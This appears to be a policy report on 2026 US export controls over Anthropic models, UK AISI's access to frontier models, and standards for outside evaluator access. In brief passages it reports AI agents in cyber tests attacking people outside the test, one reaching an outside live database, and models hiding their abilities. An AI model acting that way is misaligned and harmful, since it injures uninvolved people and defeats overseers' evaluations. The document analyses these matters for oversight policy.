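### Whether a query is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

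The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, which made it an odd basis for requiring a licence for a British or Japanese user.

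It is also doubtful that someone who queries a model receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the user sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the source code. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, wrote that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software as outside the rules if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS does not have it yet.

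Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a foreign company with enough of a model's answers could build a similar one. Recent copying campaigns have been large enough to give this argument some force. Harvard Law Review compares access to a model with access to finished software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

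Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer might also be controlled if it contained information necessary to develop something already on the export lists. This could apply to some answers that a government tester requests with the safeguards off, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention particular outputs.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent and left the legal question open. Under either reading, sending a copy of the weights to a foreign server is much more clearly an export than giving a foreign tester an answer to a question.

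### Government control after the order

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, almost all new releases would stop. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote that the action raised important questions for AI developers generally (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

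Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security reported this suspicion without endorsing it, and pointed out that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later count against the theory that the government targeted only Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request before launch rather than an order after launch, as Anthropic did.

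Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected most to the government's unpredictability. The executive order of 2 June had kept pre-release testing voluntary, and lobbying had reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. Ten days after the order, the government used compulsory powers on models already in use.

The government kept its influence after the controls ended. In July, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for its cyber model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. That may be formally right, but a company that has just lost its two best models for two weeks or more has good reason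 to treat the government's requests as orders.

### AISI's access from June to October

AISI almost certainly lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, because the order applied to foreign government agencies and Anthropic had disabled the models for all users. The list of 26 June contained only US organizations. By 25 July, AISI was running Mythos 5 again, in the cyber tests in which agents attacked outsiders. It most likely regained access after the controls ended on 30 June.

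The exact date and terms of its return are not public. AISI was testing as a trusted partner, with the cyber classifiers off. It is not known whether US officials had to agree first. AISI did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release on 1 September. IT Pro reported that this was the first Anthropic model for which AISI was left out of pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that the model was limited to a set of US organizations.

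On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists these three as the models affected. A senior official told Politico that the purpose was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as saying this "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

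This is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June release, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the last week of August. The claim could still be true if US agencies had finished with both models first. It was also odd to delay access to public models. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for two days when the story appeared, so AISI could use the ordinary version like any other customer. The request deprived AISI of early access and access without safeguards, which are the two things a government tester most needs.

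On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that developers may now share models with AISI before release but do not have to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report, and point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. By the time of the Politico report, AISI had already lacked early access to Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks.

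The loss came at a bad time for Mythos 5.1. AISI had seen Mythos 5 attack real people in July, and Anthropic's own simulations suggested that the new version was much less likely to do so. AISI was the obvious outside body to check that improvement before release.

### The European Union, Japan and other allies

According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received access as part of Glasswing's expansion. If that access began on 2 June, ENISA had the model for ten days at most. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would regain access, but the September limit on Mythos 5.1 would have left any European user on the older version.

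ENISA and the European Commission's AI Office need access for different purposes. ENISA helps governments and companies defend their systems, and it can use Mythos for that work. The AI Office supervises developers under the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is following the law, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

This power applies most clearly to a model on sale in Europe, such as Fable, and less clearly to a version that only selected American organizations can use. An order like the one in June could also create a conflict in which European law requires a developer to admit the regulator's testers and American law forbids it.

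The order's definition of a foreign person covered Japan's government testing institute as well as AISI. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap in cyber defence between member countries and others.

Britain and Canada took a smaller step on 13 October. In the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), they agreed to share information on AI risks and abilities and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Canada could benefit from AISI's work without its own access to the models, if AISI's agreements with developers allow it to share the results.

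### Cooperation before 2026

American and British testers once worked together much more closely. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together, exchange staff and run at least one joint exercise. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute, since renamed CAISI, access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The US institute planned to work with its British partner to give the companies feedback.

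The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Each ran its own tests and consulted the other. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards and found that they could routinely get round them. On 40 public hacking challenges, the US institute found that o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tried. Two sets of testers with different methods were more likely to notice an error than one, and neither had to rely on the developer's figures.

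CAISI has since expanded its access. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI and AISI still cooperate, for example on tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But anyone can download the weights of some of the models they compare, so they can test those without any government's agreement.

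A wider group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Members compare methods and run joint exercises so that a test gives similar results in different countries. The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Membership does not give an institute the right to test a withheld model, so it still needs its own agreement with the developer.

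### Three ways to share a model with an ally

An allied government can receive test results, query the model on servers in the developer's country, or run a copy in its own country. The table covers the case where the developer is American.

| Method | Research value | Added exposure | How easily the US could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | Low to moderate: the ally learns what somebody else measured | Very small for the model, but details of unpatched flaws could leak | Easily, by classifying or withholding the results |
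| Queries on US servers | High: the ally runs its own tests and reads the transcripts | Stolen logins, misuse, copied answers and harm during tests | Immediately |
| Copy hosted abroad | Highest: it could allow full study of the internals | All of the above, plus another place to steal the weights | With difficulty, if the ally controls the hardware |

#### Test results

Results alone are useful to officials who need to know how urgently to strengthen their defences. They are much less useful to testers, because a score depends on choices it doesn't show. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. An ally that received only the final figure could not tell how much it depended on that choice.

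An ally could get more from this method by supplying the test. AISI wrote Inspect, a free program for running AI evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States already use it. AISI could send CAISI a test written for Inspect, and CAISI could run it on the withheld model and return the scores with a sample of transcripts. AISI would have to show CAISI its test and depend on CAISI to reply. The government that ordered CAISI to stop publishing its reports would separately decide whether CAISI could share results privately with an ally.

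#### Queries on American servers

AISI normally tests models in this way. The risk from logins is modest if few institutes take part. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, an institute with 20 accounts has about a 2% chance of at least one compromise.

The developer can also easily limit copying when it knows the institute and caps its queries. The cyber tests carry a larger risk, as AISI's July incident showed, but that incident had nothing to do with AISI being foreign. The American developers' own tests had failed in similar ways.

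The main weakness for an ally is that one letter can end its access the same day. A tester could have to abandon an evaluation halfway through, just as the model goes on sale.

#### A copy hosted abroad

If an ally had a copy of the model on its own machines, its researchers could work on activations and gradients without the developer watching, and could continue if the US withdrew remote access. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski that recommends running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". Their main concern is Britain's critical infrastructure, where a sudden loss of service could be dangerous. An interruption is usually less serious for safety researchers.

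Moving the servers to Britain wouldn't be enough to protect AISI's access, because the June controls also covered transfers of the models within and between foreign countries. An American company running Mythos in a London data centre would still have needed a licence to let AISI use it. The British government would have to control the machines itself, and even then it would have only the version it had already received. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 within five months of Mythos 5, and the US could refuse to let the company send the next version.

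Every copy also gives thieves another target. Suppose ten allies each held a copy, and nine had a 0.5% yearly chance of having it stolen while the tenth had a 5% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 9%, compared with about 4% without the tenth ally. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why treating all allies alike is risky.

Copies of some frontier models may already be abroad, because cloud companies serve customers from data centres in many countries. If Fable 5 runs in one of those data centres, the weights of Mythos 5 are there too. That would weaken the objection to hosting a copy of Mythos 5 in that country, but it would be a poor reason to give one to a government with less secure machines.

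### Sharing with allies and the case for restraint

The dispute in June shows why independent checks are useful. The government thought the Amazon report justified a worldwide ban, and Anthropic thought it showed almost nothing. AISI, which sold no competing product and had already attacked Fable's safeguards, could have tested the claim quickly, but the ban removed the access it would have needed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, partly to help find ways around safeguards.

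Allies also need the models for defence. They use much of the same software as the United States, and attacks can spread quickly across borders through shared suppliers and banks. Chatham House argues that denying foreign institutes access does not better prepare the United States for a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the shared evidence that governments would rely on. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries when the order came. Those outside the United States lost a tool for finding flaws in their own code, but the order did not stop attackers from using any models they already had.

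Allies that fear another cut-off may spend money on substitutes or turn to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for the Galileo system partly because the United States might one day deny it GPS. They doubt, however, that Britain could build a competing frontier model.

Some of the arguments for restraint are still sound. Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours, so the US government had reason to want to fix its own networks before more people could use such a model. Each new agency adds staff who might leak a result or lose a login. A government may also pass what it learns to its own partners, who have made no promises to the developer. Allies also differ greatly in how well they protect secrets, so the security of a long list of trusted partners depends on its least secure members.

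These arguments support a short delay and a careful choice of partners, but they are much weaker reasons to exclude an institute like AISI altogether. Giving AISI access would add a few dozen accounts at most, and the companies have tested with it for years. The US could often still secure its own systems first if AISI tested at the same time as CAISI, under an agreement not to share unpatched flaws. If the US insisted on testing first, it could limit its head start to a week or two and still leave AISI time to test before release.

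It therefore seems best for the few institutes that can run dangerous tests safely to query the models on American servers. Other institutes could receive the results and submit their own tests. Keeping copies of the most capable models abroad for safety research is hard to justify while even their developers cannot protect them from the strongest attackers.

Institutes with query access would still need some protection against another suspension like the one on 12 June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees with each other, because a commercial contract with Anthropic is no use if the US government forbids Anthropic to honour it. Such a guarantee could require the US to give written reasons and a few days' notice before cutting off an allied institute, except during an active attack. AISI could then at least save its records and finish the runs it had started.

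## Attempts at a common standard for outside access

Outside testers mostly negotiate access with each developer separately, so the terms vary from model to model. A common standard could settle in advance what access evaluators get and how they must protect the model. The European Union published rules for outside evaluations in July 2025, a taskforce convened by RUSI proposed a framework in May 2026, and six American companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026.

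### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code's rules on outside testers are in its safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

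A company that signs the chapter promises to have independent evaluators test its model for serious risks before putting it on the market. It has to give them adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, token scores and raw reasoning text, as well as the version with "the fewest safety mitigations". It should also give them relevant information about training data and past tests, enough computing power, and help with technical problems. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

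The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, their own security procedures and an agreement to protect confidential information. It also requires background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of an unreleased model, and these checks could apply to an evaluator with full internal access.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without their permission. This restriction protects the tests, but it conflicts with the monitoring that companies use to catch misuse and copying. An evaluator could resolve the conflict by permitting automated security checks while forbidding the company to train on the data or study the test questions.

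#### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't stop them from publishing findings for more than 30 business days. METR had weaker protection when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

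This duty could help the researchers whom Anthropic's cyber programme leaves out. The Code generally treats versions with different safeguards as one model. Anthropic therefore seems obliged to give some evaluators access to Claude Fable without its filters, meaning Mythos or an even less restricted version. The duty is less clear for a model like Mythos Preview, which had no public version.

#### Exceptions

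A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, and the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A developer's new strongest model should rarely qualify. But a company that releases frequent small updates might be able to compare each one with the last, and so make a large change over time without an outside test.

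The other exception covers companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Few groups can safely test an unfiltered model's hacking ability, so a company could fail to find evaluators even if it wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny.

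A larger gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The full assessment, which involves outside evaluators, is required only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the company can rely on lighter tests that don't have to meet the same standards. The months of internal use that METR examined in its Frontier Risk Report could therefore pass without any outsider seeing the model.

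#### Signatories and enforcement

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act for models it offers in Europe, but it can show compliance in another way.

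The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them for another year, whether by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. It therefore could not act at the time on the one-week outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although one of the exceptions may have applied.

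For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Each signatory must send the AI Office a report on its model that describes the access it gave to its own testers and to outsiders. The AI Office can therefore compare the two levels of access without waiting for a complaint from an evaluator, who may be reluctant to complain if they hope to be invited back. The AI Office needs technical staff to judge these reports, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

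### Turning "appropriate" into levels

The Code's key phrase, "as appropriate", is vague enough that a developer could read it as allowing query access in nearly every case, while an evaluator could read it as a right to activations whenever they might help. Under the Code, appropriate measures may follow best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues matched these three standards to their access levels.

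They treat AL1, query access without safeguards, as best practice and the minimum under the Code. They reason that evaluators must get the least restricted version of the model after release, and that giving it to them a few weeks earlier creates similar security risks and costs. It would therefore be odd to require this access only after release.

AL2 corresponds to the state of the art because companies had already provided most of this access to at least some outsiders. They had let some fine-tune models or see token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers and details of known weaknesses. AL3, with full access to activations and gradients, goes beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

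This approach lets companies partly set their own standard. Best practice means what developers generally accept as the best way to manage risk, so the standard can stay low if they all offer little access. But a single company that offers more can raise the state of the art for everyone. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI's November agreement to host Apollo for four months went well beyond that. The Commission could cite that agreement if another signatory calls such access impractical, although it might not accept one company's experiment as the state of the art.

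The levels are an interpretation and have no legal force. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what companies provide, and they warn that following best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply. Still, their levels are much easier to use in a negotiation than the word "appropriate", because an evaluator can ask for fine-tuning and token probabilities, and a company that refuses has to explain which of them is too risky. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, has a similar problem to the Code. It calls for "sufficient technical access" but doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary.

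### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

The RUSI taskforce focused on the security risks of giving evaluators access. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote its report, held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and cybersecurity. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, funded the work. But the report assigns most of the technical work to developers, so it does not read as a case for refusing access.

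The taskforce rated how much each kind of access would help with each kind of attack or failure. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access clearly helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows four of the eight kinds of access.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals | Seeing training data |
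|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Learning how to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
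| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the work | Medium | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |

Hurel and colleagues concluded that changing a model's internals carries the highest overall risk, while querying the model and seeing the results of earlier evaluations carry the lowest. Query access still gets a medium rating for theft because the taskforce counts distillation as theft.

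#### What the ratings can and cannot support

The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and public incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. A "high" rating means that an attacker would find the access very useful, though the attack may still be rare. Because the ratings don't measure how often attacks happen, a developer can't use the matrix to calculate whether ten more evaluators would add an acceptable amount of risk.

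Data on actual incidents is scarce, and some of the report's examples have little to do with evaluators. For example, to illustrate access that continues after the work ends, it cites a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models that a contractor had left open to anyone. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data from real evaluations and revising the ratings as it comes in.

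The categories are also broad enough to mislead. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, although stolen weights are a much greater loss than stolen activations. If a researcher trains a probe on the developer's server and receives only its scores, the high rating for theft surely overstates the risk. A secure enclave could reduce it further.

Similarly, "changing internals" covers both fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights or safety controls. The taskforce worries about tampering because it can affect everyone who later uses the model. But a developer can fine-tune a separate copy for an evaluator and delete it afterwards, which leaves the public model unchanged. Fine-tuning was the most useful technique in AISI's game with models that hid their abilities, so a developer that refused all access in the riskiest category would lose one of the best ways to find such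 behaviour.

The most serious omission is harm a model causes on its own initiative. Hurel and colleagues mention models that pursue unintended goals, but limit their analysis mainly to human attackers and mistakes. Two months after publication, agents in AISI's test attacked people outside the test, though no human wanted them to. A version written after July would need a row for that risk, with a high rating for connecting an unfiltered model to the internet.

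The analysis also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government testers such as AISI and CAISI. These institutes have some of the deepest access and may work with classified material, so the ratings might not apply to them without changes.

#### Controls and responsibilities

For most of the risks, the taskforce suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls. The table gives the main ones.

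| Risk | The developer's responsibility | Shared with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports | Session logs, staff screening, destruction of data after use |
| Learning how to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the test, need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | A ban on collecting answers for distillation |
| Getting round safeguards | Fine-tuning in a sandbox | Time limits, rules for disclosing flaws |
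| Use of the model to cause harm | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting, quick reports of dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving the system | Training, notice of incidents |
| Stolen logins | Multi-factor login, hardware keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring, a security assessment before access begins |
| Access that outlasts the work | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, removal of dormant accounts |

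The table does not make evaluators solely responsible for any control. This suits small research groups, which would struggle to build secure systems themselves. The table has no row for tampering with the model, although that is one of the four risks rated high for access that allows changes to the model's internals. Fine-tuning in a sandbox would address part of that risk.

When two parties share a responsibility, each may assume the other has handled it. This happened when Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. An access agreement should therefore specify which person checks each shared control, and when.

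### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms more critically, as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

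The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

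None of these five commitments mentions access to a model or sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could check a company's controls by reading policies, inspecting logs and interviewing staff, without ever prompting the model. Such an audit could be valuable, and might have found the missing permission check that apparently let hobbyists use Mythos Preview. But it could not establish whether a model hides its abilities or would attack outsiders during a test.

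The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to check. Each company sets its own standards and hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid a harsh verdict. METR avoids this conflict of interest by taking no payment for its assessments.

The June executive order covers early access to models only for government agencies. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. Unless the companies add their own terms, an auditor hired under the accord will have to negotiate access to the model like any other outsider.

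Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither appears on the Commission's list of signatories to the European Code. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

### Who decides, what outsiders get and who pays for a breach

| | EU Code of Practice | RUSI framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
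| Who chooses the outsiders | The company, from qualified evaluators | The company | The company |
| Who can enforce it | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Nobody | Nobody, while it stays voluntary |
| What the company must provide | Adequate access, information, time and computing power | Nothing specific, but controls to match the access it grants | An external audit, with no stated access to the model |
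| Who bears the cost of a breach | The company answers to the Commission for its security, and evaluators must protect confidential information | The contract decides, with possible liability waivers for good-faith research | The published commitments do not address it |

The Code is the strongest of the three for evaluators because a regulator can act if a company gives them too little access. But the company still chooses its evaluators, whereas a regulator makes that choice under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A qualified critic may therefore get no access if the company doesn't want to invite them.

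The Code requires less protection against theft than the proposals for Security Level 5 (SL5). Its minimum covers insiders and an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The draft SL5 standard is designed for an attacker with about a hundred times as many experts and a far larger budget. Companies that sign the Code must also consider other attackers they expect, so a developer of a model like Mythos should plan for attacks by states. But a company could meet the stated minimum and still be an easy target for a state.

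If an evaluator had to pay for a leaked model, no small non-profit could afford to accept deep access. But if the developer always paid, a careless evaluator would have less reason to improve its security. The RUSI proposals suggest a reasonable compromise, in which the developer assesses the evaluator's security before granting access, then waives liability for honest mistakes. An evaluator that ignored the agreed controls would lose that protection.

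Such a contract does little for the victims of a test that goes wrong, because they never signed it. The organization whose live database Claude reached, for example, had not agreed to any evaluation. None of the three schemes has a clear rule for compensating such victims. The fairest rule would probably be that whoever controlled the part that failed pays. The tester would usually pay for harm caused by an open network connection, and the developer for harm caused by a false assurance about the model. If both had agreed to run an unfiltered model with internet access, they could share the cost, and the victim could claim the full amount from either one without proving which was at fault.
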